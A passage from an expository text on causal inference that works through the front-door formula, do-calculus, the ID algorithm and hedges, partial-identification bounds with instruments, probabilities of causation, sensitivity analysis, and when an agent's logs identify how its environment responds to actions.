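The level Z has one back-door path to Y, Z ← X ← U → Y, and adjusting for X blocks it. Averaged over people who do and do not take tablets, the chance of staying well is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.60 with an adequate level and 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.40 with a low one.

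Since tablets work only through the level, the two effects combine as follows:

- everyone takes tablets: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56
- nobody takes tablets: 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.46

The tablets raise the chance of staying well by 10 percentage points, and confounding accounts for the other 24. We can check this against the model that generated the table, in which half the people are robust. Tablets are taken by 80% of robust people and 20% of the others. The chance of staying well is 0.2, plus 0.2 if the person has an adequate level, plus another 0.4 if the person is robust. If everyone takes tablets, the chance is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56, which matches the result calculated from the recorded data without using U.

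In general, this is the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

Here x is the value being set, and x′ runs over all the values of X. Judea Pearl's front-door criterion gives three conditions under which the formula holds: Z blocks every directed path from X to Y, no back-door path from X to Z is open, and X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y. Wu and Robeva show that only the first condition is necessary. They give examples where the formula holds even though one or both of the other conditions fail, and they prove the formula under weaker conditions. Finding an exact criterion, like the one for adjustment, remains an open problem.

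Good applications are hard to find because the assumptions are strict. The formula gives the wrong answer if robust people also eat better, because robustness then affects the vitamin level directly, or if the tablets improve health in some way that the blood test does not measure.

### The three rules of do-calculus

In the front-door argument, we combined the two effects without justifying the step in detail. Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, makes such steps rigorous with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). Each rule involves disjoint sets of variables X, Y, Z and W, and applies if X and W together d-separate Z from Y after we delete certain arrows from the graph.

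1. **Adding or dropping an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if the separation holds after we delete the arrows into X.
2. **Exchanging an action for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if it holds after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. **Adding or dropping an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if it holds after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows into Z, except those into any member of Z that still has a directed path to W.

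Rule 1 is ordinary d-separation in the graph that remains after someone sets X. For rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths from Z. If these are blocked, observing Z at some value gives the same prediction for Y as setting Z to that value. The kidney-stone calculation relied on this rule to treat the recorded success rate for each stone size as the rate a doctor would get by imposing the treatment.

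A barometer illustrates rule 3. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings rain, but the needle does not affect the weather, so P(rain | do(needle = low)) equals P(rain). *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021) uses the same example but puts this probability at zero, which is correct only if it never rains. The exception in rule 3 covers cases such as a photograph W of the needle. A photograph of a low reading is evidence of rain if the needle moves freely, but not if someone has pushed it down. So we cannot drop the action when we condition on W.

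The front-door formula relies on the equation P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(z)). Rule 2 turns the observation of Z into an action, giving P(y | do(x), do(z)). Rule 3 then drops do(x), because once someone has set the vitamin level directly, taking tablets makes no further difference.

Pearl conjectured that the rules were complete, meaning that they could derive a formula for every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta proved this in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006). Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved it independently the same year and give an overview of their results in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006). Huang and Valtorta also noticed that rule 1 is redundant, since rule 2 can turn the observation into an action and rule 3 can then drop it.

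But the rules do not specify the order in which to apply them. Someone who tries and fails to find a formula cannot tell whether the effect is unidentifiable or they have not yet found the right sequence of steps.

### The ID algorithm

The ID (identification) algorithm determines, for any graph and any effect, whether the effect can be computed without taking the action. It builds on work by Jin Tian and Pearl, who showed in 2002 how to split a distribution into parts that do not share hidden causes. Tian turned this into an identification algorithm, and Shpitser and Pearl simplified it. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) describes the modern version, which has four steps.

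A latent projection is a causal graph redrawn with only the recorded variables. A double-headed arrow replaces each hidden common cause and connects the variables it affects. If a hidden variable lies on the way from one recorded variable to another, a single arrow joins the two recorded variables. Different graphs with the same projection have the same identifiable effects, so the researcher does not need to know how many hidden variables there are or how they are arranged. The vitamin graph becomes X → Z → Y with X ↔ Y.

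The set Y\* contains Y and every variable with a directed path to Y that avoids X. Y\* splits into districts, where two variables share a district if a path of double-headed arrows within Y\* joins them. The effect of X on Y is a product with one factor per district, summed over the values of the variables in Y\* other than Y. The factor for a district D is P(d | do(everything else)), the distribution of D when someone sets all the variables outside it.

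Fixing each variable outside D, one at a time, gives the factor for D. A variable R is fixable if none of its descendants can also be reached from R along double-headed arrows. Fixing R means deleting every arrow that points into it, including double-headed ones, and dividing the current distribution by the probability of R given its non-descendants.

**Multiply the factors and sum.** If some district has a variable outside it that never becomes fixable, the algorithm reports failure.

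Dividing by a probability reweights the data. In the kidney-stone example, fixing the treatment means dividing by P(x | z), the share of patients with stone size z who received treatment x. Only 80 of the 343 patients with large stones had keyhole surgery, so each of those 80 counts as 343/80, or about 4.29 patients. Of the 357 patients with small stones, 270 had keyhole surgery, so each of those 270 counts as 357/270, or about 1.32 patients. The weighted number of successes is 234 × 1.32 + 55 × 4.29, or about 545 out of 700, the same 77.9% as before.

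For the vitamin graph, Y\* contains Z and Y. No double-headed arrow joins these two, so each forms its own district, and the effect is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | do(x, y)) P(y | do(x, z)).

Isolating the district {Z} requires fixing X and Y. X is not fixable at first, because Y is both a descendant of X and joined to it by the arrow X ↔ Y. Y has no descendants, so it can be fixed first. Dividing P(x, z, y) by P(y | x, z) leaves P(x, z), and deleting the arrows into Y removes X ↔ Y. X is then fixable, and dividing by P(x) gives P(z | x).

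The district {Y} requires fixing X and Z. This time Z goes first, since no double-headed arrow touches it. Dividing by P(z | x) leaves P(x) P(y | x, z), and deleting the arrows into Z removes X → Z. X now has no descendants, so it is fixable even though X ↔ Y is still there. Its non-descendants include Y, so we divide by the probability of x given y in the current distribution, which leaves the sum over all values of X:

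Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | x′, z).

Multiplying the two factors and summing over z gives the front-door formula. In the vitamin example, this last sum is the 0.60 or 0.40 found earlier.

The algorithm is sound, meaning that every formula it returns is correct, and complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever the effect is identifiable. Shpitser and Pearl proved completeness for their version, and Huang and Valtorta independently proved it for Tian and Pearl's. So if the algorithm fails, no other method can compute the effect from the same graph and recorded variables. The researcher has to measure something else, run an experiment or make a stronger assumption. Assuming linearity can help, for example, because the completeness proofs assume nothing about the shape of the model's functions.

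A workable order of fixing can be found without searching through all n! possible orders of n variables. Shpitser explains that fixing only deletes arrows, and deleting an arrow never makes a fixable variable unfixable, so the algorithm can fix any available variable and never has to backtrack. The original version, by Shpitser and Pearl, is a seven-line procedure that calls itself on smaller problems. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026) prove in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* that, for an identifiable effect in a graph of n variables, this procedure makes at most 3 + k(n + 1) calls, where k is the number of districts it has to handle separately and is less than n. The front-door graph takes six calls, and a graph of ten variables takes at most 102. The running time is polynomial in the number of variables.

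The formula an algorithm finds can be needlessly hard to use. *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2018) gives an example in which the standard algorithm returns a long expression that divides one sum by another and involves six variables besides X and Y. An equivalent formula has no fraction and needs only two of the six. In real data, each unnecessary variable may have missing values or measurement errors that distort the estimate. Tikka and Karvanen's version of the algorithm removes such variables from the graph as it runs.

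Shpitser and Pearl also extended the method to P(y | do(x), z), the effect of x on y among people with a particular characteristic z. Doctors need such effects to evaluate a treatment plan in which each prescription depends on the latest test results.

### Why some effects are out of reach

In the simplest graph where the algorithm fails, X causes Y (X → Y) and the two have a hidden common cause (X ↔ Y), as in the fertiliser example. The algorithm would have to fix X to compute the effect, but it can't, because Y is a descendant of X and is also joined to it by a double-headed arrow, and there is no third variable to fix first.

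Two models show that the failure does not come from a flaw in the algorithm. Suppose half the population carries a gene (U = 1), and carriers never eat peanuts. Nobody has recorded who the carriers are. In addition, 10% of people get a rash for unrelated reasons.

| | The gene causes an allergy | The gene causes a dislike of the taste |
|---|---|---|
| Who eats peanuts (X = 1) | People without the gene | People without the gene |
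| Who gets a rash (Y = 1) | The unrelated 10%, and any carrier who eats peanuts | The unrelated 10% |
| Rash among people who eat peanuts | 10% | 10% |
| Rash among people who do not | 10% | 10% |
| Rash if everyone has to eat peanuts | 55% | 10% |

The models make the same predictions about everything a survey could record. In the allergy model, the people whom peanuts would harm are exactly those who avoid them, so the harm never appears in the data. If everyone had to eat peanuts, all the carriers and 10% of the rest would get a rash, which is 55% of the population.

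Tian and Pearl found a quick test for the effect of a single variable X on all the other variables together. That effect is identifiable exactly when no path of double-headed arrows leads from X to one of its direct effects. The peanut graph fails this test, but the vitamin graph passes because the only direct effect of X is Z, and no double-headed arrow touches Z.

For effects in general, the corresponding obstacle is a hedge, a structure built from C-forests. A C-forest with roots R is a set of variables, joined together by double-headed arrows, in which each member either belongs to R or has a directed path to R inside the set. A hedge for P(y | do(x)) consists of two C-forests with the same roots, one inside the other. Only the larger contains variables from X. Each root must also belong to Y or have a directed path to Y that avoids X. In the peanut graph, the larger set is {X, Y}, the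 smaller is {Y}, and the root is Y.

Shpitser and Pearl proved that a hedge always makes the effect unidentifiable by constructing two models for each hedge. In both, the hidden variables are fair coin flips. In the first model, each recorded variable is 1 if an odd number of its direct causes are 1. The second uses the same rule, except that variables in the smaller set do not depend on causes outside that set. The two models produce the same data but give different results for the intervention. Conversely, whenever the algorithm fails, the graph contains a hedge.

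The published version of this result went further and was wrong. It stated that P(y | do(x)) is identifiable if and only if there is no hedge for any effect P(y′ | do(x′)), where X′ is some or all of the variables in X and Y′ some or all of those in Y. In 2023 Shpitser corrected it with a counterexample that Ema Perković had brought to his attention. It involves two treatments, A₁ and A₂. This graph has the relevant structure:

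```
W → A₁ → Y ← A₂
W ↔ A₂
W ↔ Y
```

Suppose a researcher sets only A₂. W still affects Y through A₁, so W belongs to Y\* and shares a district with Y. To isolate that district, the algorithm would have to fix A₂, but it cannot because Y is a descendant of A₂ and the path A₂ ↔ W ↔ Y puts them in the same district. The sets {W, Y} and {W, Y, A₂} form a hedge, so the effect of A₂ alone is not identifiable.

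If the researcher sets both treatments, W no longer affects Y, so Y\* contains only Y. The algorithm can fix A₁ first, which deletes the arrow from W. W then has no descendants, so it can go next, and that deletes both double-headed arrows. Nothing now prevents the algorithm from fixing A₂. The result is

P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_w P(y, a₂ | a₁, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(a₂ | a₁, w) P(w).

The joint effect of two treatments can be identifiable even though the effect of one of them is not. The published criterion would have wrongly ruled this out because there is a hedge for A₂ alone. Under the correct condition, the algorithm fails if and only if there is a hedge for P(y | do(x)) itself. Shpitser shows that this is equivalent to the algorithm getting stuck, for some district in Y\*, before it has fixed everything outside that district. The error in the criterion did not affect the algorithm or the proof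 that it is complete.

### What if the graph is wrong?

All these results assume the graph is known, and Wu and Robeva object that researchers rarely have a complete one. Learning the graph from data is unreliable because discovery methods score poorly on real datasets.

Many effects can be computed without knowing the whole causal graph. The kidney-stone calculation needs stone size to block every back-door path between treatment and success. It does not matter what causes large stones, or whether diet and age affect each other. Wu and Robeva see this as the main reason to study simple criteria, such as the back-door and front-door conditions, even though a complete algorithm exists.

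Another reply is that any causal conclusion from observational data depends on assumptions of this kind, and a graph makes them explicit. Tikka and Karvanen describe causal models as a way to communicate assumptions. A critic of the kidney-stone result, for example, can question the specific assumption that nothing except stone size affected both the choice of treatment and its success. *Confounding* raises this doubt, noting that the availability of an experienced surgeon may have influenced which operation a patient received and could certainly have affected the outcome.

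That could reverse the conclusion again. Suppose the patients with small stones were split by surgeon as follows. The split is invented, but the totals are real.

| Small stones only | A: open surgery | B: keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced surgeon | 75 of 77 (97%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Inexperienced surgeon | 6 of 10 (60%) | 184 of 220 (84%) |
| All | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |

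Keyhole surgery would then be better with either kind of surgeon, and open surgery would have looked better only because experienced surgeons performed most of it. The published table is consistent with this explanation.

Any distribution of stone size, treatment and success fits the kidney-stone graph, and any distribution of three variables fits the front-door graph. A larger table of the same kind therefore could not provide evidence against either graph. In Koopmans and Reiersol's terms, neither is observationally restrictive. Larger graphs with missing arrows often do imply independences that researchers can test, but a graph that passes those tests still has many alternatives.

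The algorithm is fast, so researchers can rerun it with a doubtful arrow added or removed to find out which assumptions their conclusion depends on. If we add a double-headed arrow between tablets and vitamin level to the front-door graph, to allow for robust people eating better, the algorithm reports failure. The estimate of 10 percentage points therefore depends on there being no such common cause, and a researcher who wants to defend it should look for evidence on diet. Rerunning the algorithm does not make the graph any more likely to be true, and the algorithm can still produce a precise formula from a wrong graph.

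### Data that are not independent draws

The methods so far also assume that the records are independent and identically distributed, as if each patient were a separate draw from the same population, but many datasets don't meet this assumption. *Symmetries and Causality* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) considers a factory process that repeats three steps. Engineers have one long series of measurements from the running process and separate test data, some of it experimental, on a new machine that could take over one of the steps. They want to predict the output after several rounds with the new machine in place, but they have no data from the process running with that machine.

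Rabel and Runge start from the idea that makes adjustment possible, that a mechanism stays the same while its surroundings change. They assign each mechanism a symmetry, a set of transformations that leave it unchanged. In the factory, the same mechanism recurs every three time steps, so a single series contains many repetitions from which to learn it. In an ordinary sample of patients, the symmetry is that the patients are interchangeable. Identification then consists of extracting mechanisms from data in which they recur, calculating with them, and expressing the question in terms of the extracted mechanisms. For the factory, this means learning the old steps from the series and the new one from the tests, then chaining them from a given starting state.

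Do-calculus and the ID algorithm do not carry over directly to this setting, so Rabel and Runge develop a new method with counterparts of districts and hedges. For independent, identically distributed data, it identifies everything that the ID algorithm does. Whether it is complete beyond that case is an open question, about which they state four conjectures. They do not address selection bias or how to discover the symmetries, which the user must supply, just as the user of the ID algorithm must supply the graph.

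## What can be learned when an effect is not identifiable?

When the graph contains a hedge, there is no formula for the effect, but the data can still rule out many of its possible values. In the survey of exercise and sleep, half the people exercise, and 80% of those who exercise sleep well, compared with 20% of those who don't. If exercise may affect sleep and a hidden factor may affect both, the graph is the same as in the peanut example, so the effect is not identifiable.

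### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose everyone had to exercise. The half who already do so would carry on as before, and 80% of them would sleep well, which is 40% of the population. Nobody knows how the other half would sleep. At worst none of them would sleep well, and at best all of them would, so the total lies between 40% and 90%. In general,

P(X = 1, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) ≤ P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0).

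By the same argument, between 10% and 60% would sleep well if nobody exercised. The effect of exercise is the difference between the two probabilities, so it lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

James Robins published bounds of this kind in 1989, and Manski did so in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). Swanson, Hernán and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of missing data in *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables* (2018). Everyone has one outcome with the treatment and one without it, and we see only one of the two. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is justified, because the survey is consistent with any values for the missing outcomes.

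The ranges for the two probabilities have widths P(X = 0) and P(X = 1), which add up to 1. The range for the effect therefore always has width 1, half the width of the range possible without data (−1 to 1). But any interval of width 1 between −1 and 1 contains zero, so the survey cannot show whether exercise helps or harms sleep, however many people answer it.

If the outcome is a quantity such as cholesterol, the width of the bounds on the effect equals the whole range of the outcome's possible values, so someone has to set limits on that range. Swanson and colleagues calculate from the density of cholesterol that its level cannot exceed 105,200 mg/dl, but add that case studies of extreme patients could justify a limit nearer 1,100.

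### Narrowing the range

Suppose that exercise never spoils anyone's sleep. The 10% of the population who sleep well without exercise would then also sleep well with it, so at least 50% would sleep well if everyone exercised. The 10% who exercise and sleep badly would still sleep badly if they stopped, so at most 50% would sleep well if nobody exercised. The effect now lies between 0 and 0.8. The new lower limit comes from the assumption itself, which rules out a negative effect, rather than from the survey. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) points out that the ranges must agree with experimental results from the same population, so a trial could refute the assumption. If fewer than 50% slept well when everyone had to exercise, exercise must have spoiled someone's sleep.

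Suppose instead that exercisers and non-exercisers each do what is better, on average, for their own group's sleep. Then at most 20% of the non-exercisers would sleep well if they started exercising, and at most 80% of the exercisers would if they stopped, so the effect lies between −0.1 and 0.4. Swanson and colleagues discuss a similar assumption and object that it treats the outcome as the only reason for the choice, whereas people exercise for many reasons besides sleep.

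### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that is related to the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Rainfall was an instrument for the demand curve. For exercise, an instrument could be a lottery in which half the people win a gym voucher (Z = 1). Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Voucher | No voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise and sleep well | 53% | 27% |
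| Exercise and sleep badly | 17% | 3% |
| Do not exercise and sleep well | 3% | 17% |
| Do not exercise and sleep badly | 27% | 53% |

Averaging the two columns gives exactly the original survey.

In a linear model, Y = aX + U, a voucher that is unrelated to U changes the average of Y by a times the change in the average of X. Let Ȳ₁ and X̄₁ be the averages of Y and X among people with a voucher, and Ȳ₀ and X̄₀ the averages among people without one. Then, as with rainfall, the effect is a ratio:

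a = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) / (X̄₁ − X̄₀).

The voucher raises the share who sleep well from 44% to 56% and the share who exercise from 30% to 70%, so a = 0.12/0.40 = 0.3. But this model assumes that exercise has the same effect on everyone's sleep, which is hard to believe.

Without that assumption, the lottery still narrows the bounds. Winners and losers are random samples of the same population, so the no-assumption bounds from each group apply to everyone. Among the winners, 53% exercise and sleep well, and 17% exercise and sleep badly, so between 53% and 83% of the population would sleep well if everyone exercised. By the same reasoning, the losers' data imply that between 17% and 47% would sleep well if nobody exercised. The effect therefore lies between 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 and 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66, so exercise helps on average, which the survey alone could not show.

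In *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), Balke and Pearl found the tightest possible bounds by classifying people by how they respond. In this example, a person may exercise always, never, only with a voucher (a complier) or only without one (a defier). Their sleep may be always good, always bad, good only with exercise or good only without it, which makes 16 kinds of people. The share of each kind is unknown, but every percentage in the table is the sum of four of these shares, and the effect is the share of people whom exercise helps minus the share whom it harms. Finding the smallest and largest effects that fit the table is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve exactly. Balke and Pearl also solved it algebraically. The lower bound is the largest of eight expressions in the observed probabilities, and the upper bound is the smallest of eight others.

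For the vouchers, the linear program gives the same range as before, 0.06 to 0.66. It can give a narrower range when the data imply that there are defiers. Balke and Pearl invented a case in which a company mails free samples of an antacid, PeptAid, to random households. Combining the no-assumption bounds from the two groups puts the antacid's effect on the risk of an ulcer between −0.36 and 0.01. The linear program narrows this to between −0.23 and −0.15, so the antacid prevents ulcers on average.

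Data can also contradict the claim that Z is an instrument. If 80% of the losers exercised and slept well, at least 80% of the population would sleep well if everyone exercised. If 30% of the winners exercised and slept badly, at most 70% would sleep well. These limits cannot both hold, so either the lottery was unfair or the voucher affected sleep other than through exercise. Passing such tests does not prove that the instrument is valid.

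Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 what the ratio formula means when effects differ between people. They assumed monotonicity of the treatment in the instrument, which here means that there are no defiers. Then 30% of people exercise even without a voucher, 30% don't exercise even with one, and the other 40% are compliers. The voucher changes only the compliers' behaviour, so they account for the whole rise of 12 percentage points in good sleep. The average effect among them is 0.12/0.40 = 0.3. The effect on everyone else remains unidentified. We also can't list the compliers, because a winner who exercises might have done so anyway.

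### A lottery for health insurance

In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer adults on a waiting list places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Swanson and colleagues analysed 18,854 of these adults to find how coverage affects the chance of visiting an emergency department within 18 months. Some winners never obtained coverage, and some losers qualified by another route. With the lottery as an instrument and no further assumptions, the effect lies between −0.287 and 0.452, so covering everyone could greatly reduce or greatly increase the share of people who visit.

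An earlier analysis had estimated the effect among compliers and generally concluded that coverage increases visits. Compliers make up 26% of the study population if there are no defiers, people who would have obtained coverage only after losing the draw. A defier might have looked for another way to qualify after losing, but never finished the application after winning. Swanson and colleagues found that if 1.3% or more of the population are defiers, the data no longer determine even the direction of the effect on compliers. With 5% defiers, that effect lies between −0.122 and 0.194.

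A little medical knowledge narrows the range of possible effects much more when the outcome is rare. Only 2.6% of the study population made an emergency visit for chest pain or a heart condition. Assuming no defiers, the effect of coverage on such visits lies between −0.159 and 0.579. The range is this wide because nobody knows what people whose coverage did not depend on the lottery would have done with the opposite coverage status. If at most 5% of them would have made such a visit, the range shrinks to −0.020 to 0.017. A limit of 2% would exclude zero, but that is a bold assumption when the average rate is 2.6%.

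### Was the treatment necessary?

Someone exercises and sleeps well. Would they have slept badly without the exercise? Tian and Pearl call the probability that they would the probability of necessity, PN. A survey alone allows any value from 0 to 1, and so does a trial alone, unless we make further assumptions. Together they can narrow it:

[P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))] / P(X = 1, Y = 1) ≤ PN ≤ [P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1),

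where 0 replaces a negative lower bound and 1 replaces an upper bound above 1.

Suppose a trial finds that 40% of people would sleep well if nobody exercised. Non-exercisers who sleep well make up 10% of the population, so the other 30% must be current exercisers. Currently, 40% of the population exercise and sleep well, and 10% exercise and sleep badly. Exercisers who now sleep badly can therefore make up at most 10 of the 30 percentage points, and those who now sleep well make up the remaining 20 to 30. This means that 10% to 20% of the population exercise and sleep well but would have slept badly without exercise. Dividing by the 40% who exercise and sleep well gives a probability of necessity (PN) between 0.25 and 0.5. If exercise never harms sleep, PN is exactly 0.25.

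Tian and Pearl apply the formula to an invented lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the drug looks almost harmless. Outside the trial, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Non-users are half the population, so their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 people overall, which is already the death rate the trial predicts if nobody takes the drug. This means that no user would have died without the drug, and PN is 1. The result depends heavily on the exact figures: if the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 in 1,000, the lower bound would have been 0 and the upper bound still 1.

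A treatment can also help on average and still cause a particular person's harm. In the PeptAid case, the plaintiff received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer. Balke and Pearl calculate that at least 93% of such people would have had no ulcer without the drug, although the drug reduces ulcers in the population.

Courts often use a simpler rule for legal responsibility, requiring that the exposure more than double the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, PN is at least 1 minus the reciprocal of the relative risk, so a doubled risk implies a PN of at least 0.5. The rule is conservative because PN can exceed 0.5 at lower relative risks. Partial knowledge of the causal graph can tighten these bounds, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

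### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption would have to fail to overturn a conclusion. The Oregon calculation with different shares of defiers is one example. For hidden confounding, suppose that learning the hidden factor would change the predicted rate of good sleep by at most Γ, both among people who exercise and among those who don't. The notes *Causal Inference* show that the effect then lies within 2Γ of the observed difference, which is 0.6 in the survey.

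We can halve this margin. The 80% rate can be wrong only for the half of the population who do not exercise, and the 20% rate only for the half who do. Each therefore contributes an error of at most Γ/2, so the effect lies within Γ of 0.6. The hidden factor would have to shift the predicted rate by at least 60 percentage points to reduce the effect to zero.

Another measure is how unevenly the factor is distributed between the two groups. Good sleep is four times as common among exercisers as among the rest. If exercise has no effect and a single yes-or-no factor produces this ratio, that factor must be at least four times as common among exercisers. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this argument in 1959 to defend the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of nonsmokers, so a hidden factor that fully explained the association would have to be at least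 nine times as common among smokers.

These thresholds do not show whether such a confounder exists. Working hours alone probably don't affect sleep strongly enough, but working hours, age and health together might.

### Computing bounds in larger problems

The number of response types grows quickly. A yes-or-no variable with four yes-or-no causes can respond to them in 65,536 ways. Separate hidden causes are also independent, which imposes equations in which unknown probabilities are multiplied together. The problem is then a polynomial program, which is much harder to solve than a linear one. The tool Autobounds repeatedly divides the space of possible solutions to obtain tighter guaranteed bounds, but *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) warns that such methods may fail to converge in complex settings.

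*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) proves a test for when one linear program is enough to compute the bounds. The test is necessary and sufficient for discrete variables when each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes. In one example, X affects Y, Y affects Z and Z affects W, with one hidden cause behind X and Y and another behind Z and W. The probability that Y would be 1 if someone set X, plus the probability that W would be 1 if someone set Z, is linear in the unknowns. The probability that both would happen is not linear, because it is a product of two unknown quantities. It becomes linear if the first event is instead that Y is 1 without anyone setting X, because the data determine that probability. Bellot's software package, partialid, runs the linear program when the test allows it and a harder optimisation when it does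 not.

*Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) obtains bounds from the order in which the variables can affect one another, without needing a full graph. Explicit formulas like Balke and Pearl's eight expressions are less promising, because with an instrument the number of expressions needed grows exponentially with the number of values the outcome can take, as *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (2026) proves. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) use similar methods to bound what an agent will do in a new environment.

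### Wide bounds or a single number?

Researchers disagree about whether to report a wide range based on weak assumptions or a single estimate based on stronger ones. In *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*, Levis, Bonvini and colleagues (2025) used data on 3,010 young men to bound the effect of education beyond high school on the chance of earning more than the median wage. Their instrument was living near a four-year college. After adjusting for family background and other recorded traits, they estimated that the effect lies between −0.405 and 0.546.

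An earlier analysis of the same data had also assumed that hidden confounders do not change how strongly college affects wages, or how strongly living near a college affects attendance. This assumption identifies the effect, but two ways of estimating it gave 0.079 and 0.344, with wide 95% confidence intervals of −0.355 to 1.000 and −0.373 to 0.938. Levis and colleagues' interval from the bounds, −0.454 to 0.597, was narrower than either, although it rested on weaker assumptions.

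Those who prefer a point estimate can reply that a range from large harm to large benefit is little help in planning a budget, and that an assumption need not be exactly true to give a useful answer. Estimating the effect among compliers is a compromise, since it requires only the assumption that there are no defiers. Critics object that nobody can identify the members of this group. How much this matters depends on the decision, since a state that plans to repeat the lottery mainly needs to know the effect among compliers, while one that plans to cover everyone also needs to know the effect among the rest. Swanson and colleagues recommend reporting bounds and point estimates side by side under several sets of assumptions, so that readers can see which assumption produces which conclusion.

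Even wide bounds on an effect can support a decision. Suppose a planner must either require everyone to exercise or forbid it, cares only about sleep, and knows only that the effect of exercise on sleep lies between −0.2 and 0.8. Requiring exercise could turn out worse than forbidding it by at most 20 percentage points, while forbidding it could turn out worse by as much as 80. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should therefore require exercise, even though the data do not show that it helps.

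## When do records of one policy reveal how the environment responds to actions?

Planning requires knowing how the environment would respond to each available action. Often the only evidence is a log of the states an agent was in, the actions it took and the states that came next. With unlimited data, the log shows how often each next state followed each action the agent took. But these frequencies may not predict what happens when someone else chooses the actions. The agent may never have tried some actions, its actions may have followed the state so closely that the effects of the two can't be separated, or it may have acted on information that isn't in the log.

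### Untried actions

If two tic-tac-toe players always follow the same fixed strategy, which opens in the centre, every game is identical. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, calculate that logs of such play contain at most 10 of the 5,478 boards that can arise. The log would be the same if the rules made opening in a corner lose at once, so the result of that move is not identifiable from it.

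A neural network trained on such logs may learn to ignore the action. If an agent always does the same thing in a given state, the state alone predicts what comes next, so the network can reach the lowest possible error without using the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes this as a world model degenerating into a prediction of behaviour. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) proposes to address this by training the model to pick out the action that the agent took from plausible alternatives. However, a model can partly succeed at this by learning the agent's habits instead of how the environment responds.

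*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that planning with such a model is risky because an optimised policy may select actions whose consequences are poorly represented in the data. The log of a failure may not show what to repair. Suppose a delivery robot always takes a ten-minute route when a six-minute one exists. Its planner compares this route with only one other, which its world model predicts will take twelve minutes. That second route may actually be the six-minute one. Or the prediction may be right, and the six-minute route may be a third one that the planner never considers. The logs are the same in both cases, but a better world model would help only in the first.

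Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove a general version of this. For a fixed planner and world model, they construct environments that produce identical logs but in which the planner's share of the lost reward ranges from none to all. Any estimate of that share from the logs has a worst-case expected error of at least half the total loss. The world model may be perfectly accurate on everything in the log, so the ambiguity can lie entirely in what untried actions would do, and trying them can resolve it.

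### Feedback

An agent can use a wide range of actions and still leave their effects unidentifiable. Let x be a room's temperature relative to its target, and u the output of a heating and cooling system. Suppose the next temperature is

x′ = ax + bu + noise,

and the controller always sets u = −0.5x. Substituting for u gives x′ = (a − 0.5b)x + noise, so the log determines only a − 0.5b. If this is 0.4, then a = 0.9 and b = 1 fit the data, but so do a = 0.65 and b = 0.5. The two models disagree about any other way of running the system:

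| Average next temperature | a = 0.9, b = 1 | a = 0.65, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual policy, u = −0.5x | 0.4x | 0.4x |
| System switched off, u = 0 | 0.9x | 0.65x |
| Stronger response, u = −0.9x | 0 | 0.2x |

The log may contain every temperature and every output, but it always pairs them in the same way. Independent variation in u solves the problem. If the controller sets u = −0.5x + e, where e is a random disturbance unrelated to the temperature or the noise, then

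x′ = (a − 0.5b)x + be + noise.

The response to e gives b, which then determines a. Data from a second policy would also identify both coefficients. If the controller used u = −0.2x for a while, the log would also give the value of a − 0.2b. If that value were 0.7, combining it with the result from the first policy would give b = 1 and a = 0.9.

Because the model is linear, any disturbance is enough in principle, but a small one makes b hard to estimate. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and e has standard deviation 0.1, the standard error of b is still about 0.1 after 10,000 steps, and halving the disturbance quadruples the data needed for the same precision. Low prediction error on the log is also misleading. If the first model in the table is true, the second model's predictions are off by 0.5e, which adds only 0.0025 to its mean squared error. Varying the output with a standard deviation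 of 1 around its usual setting would raise the added error to 0.25.

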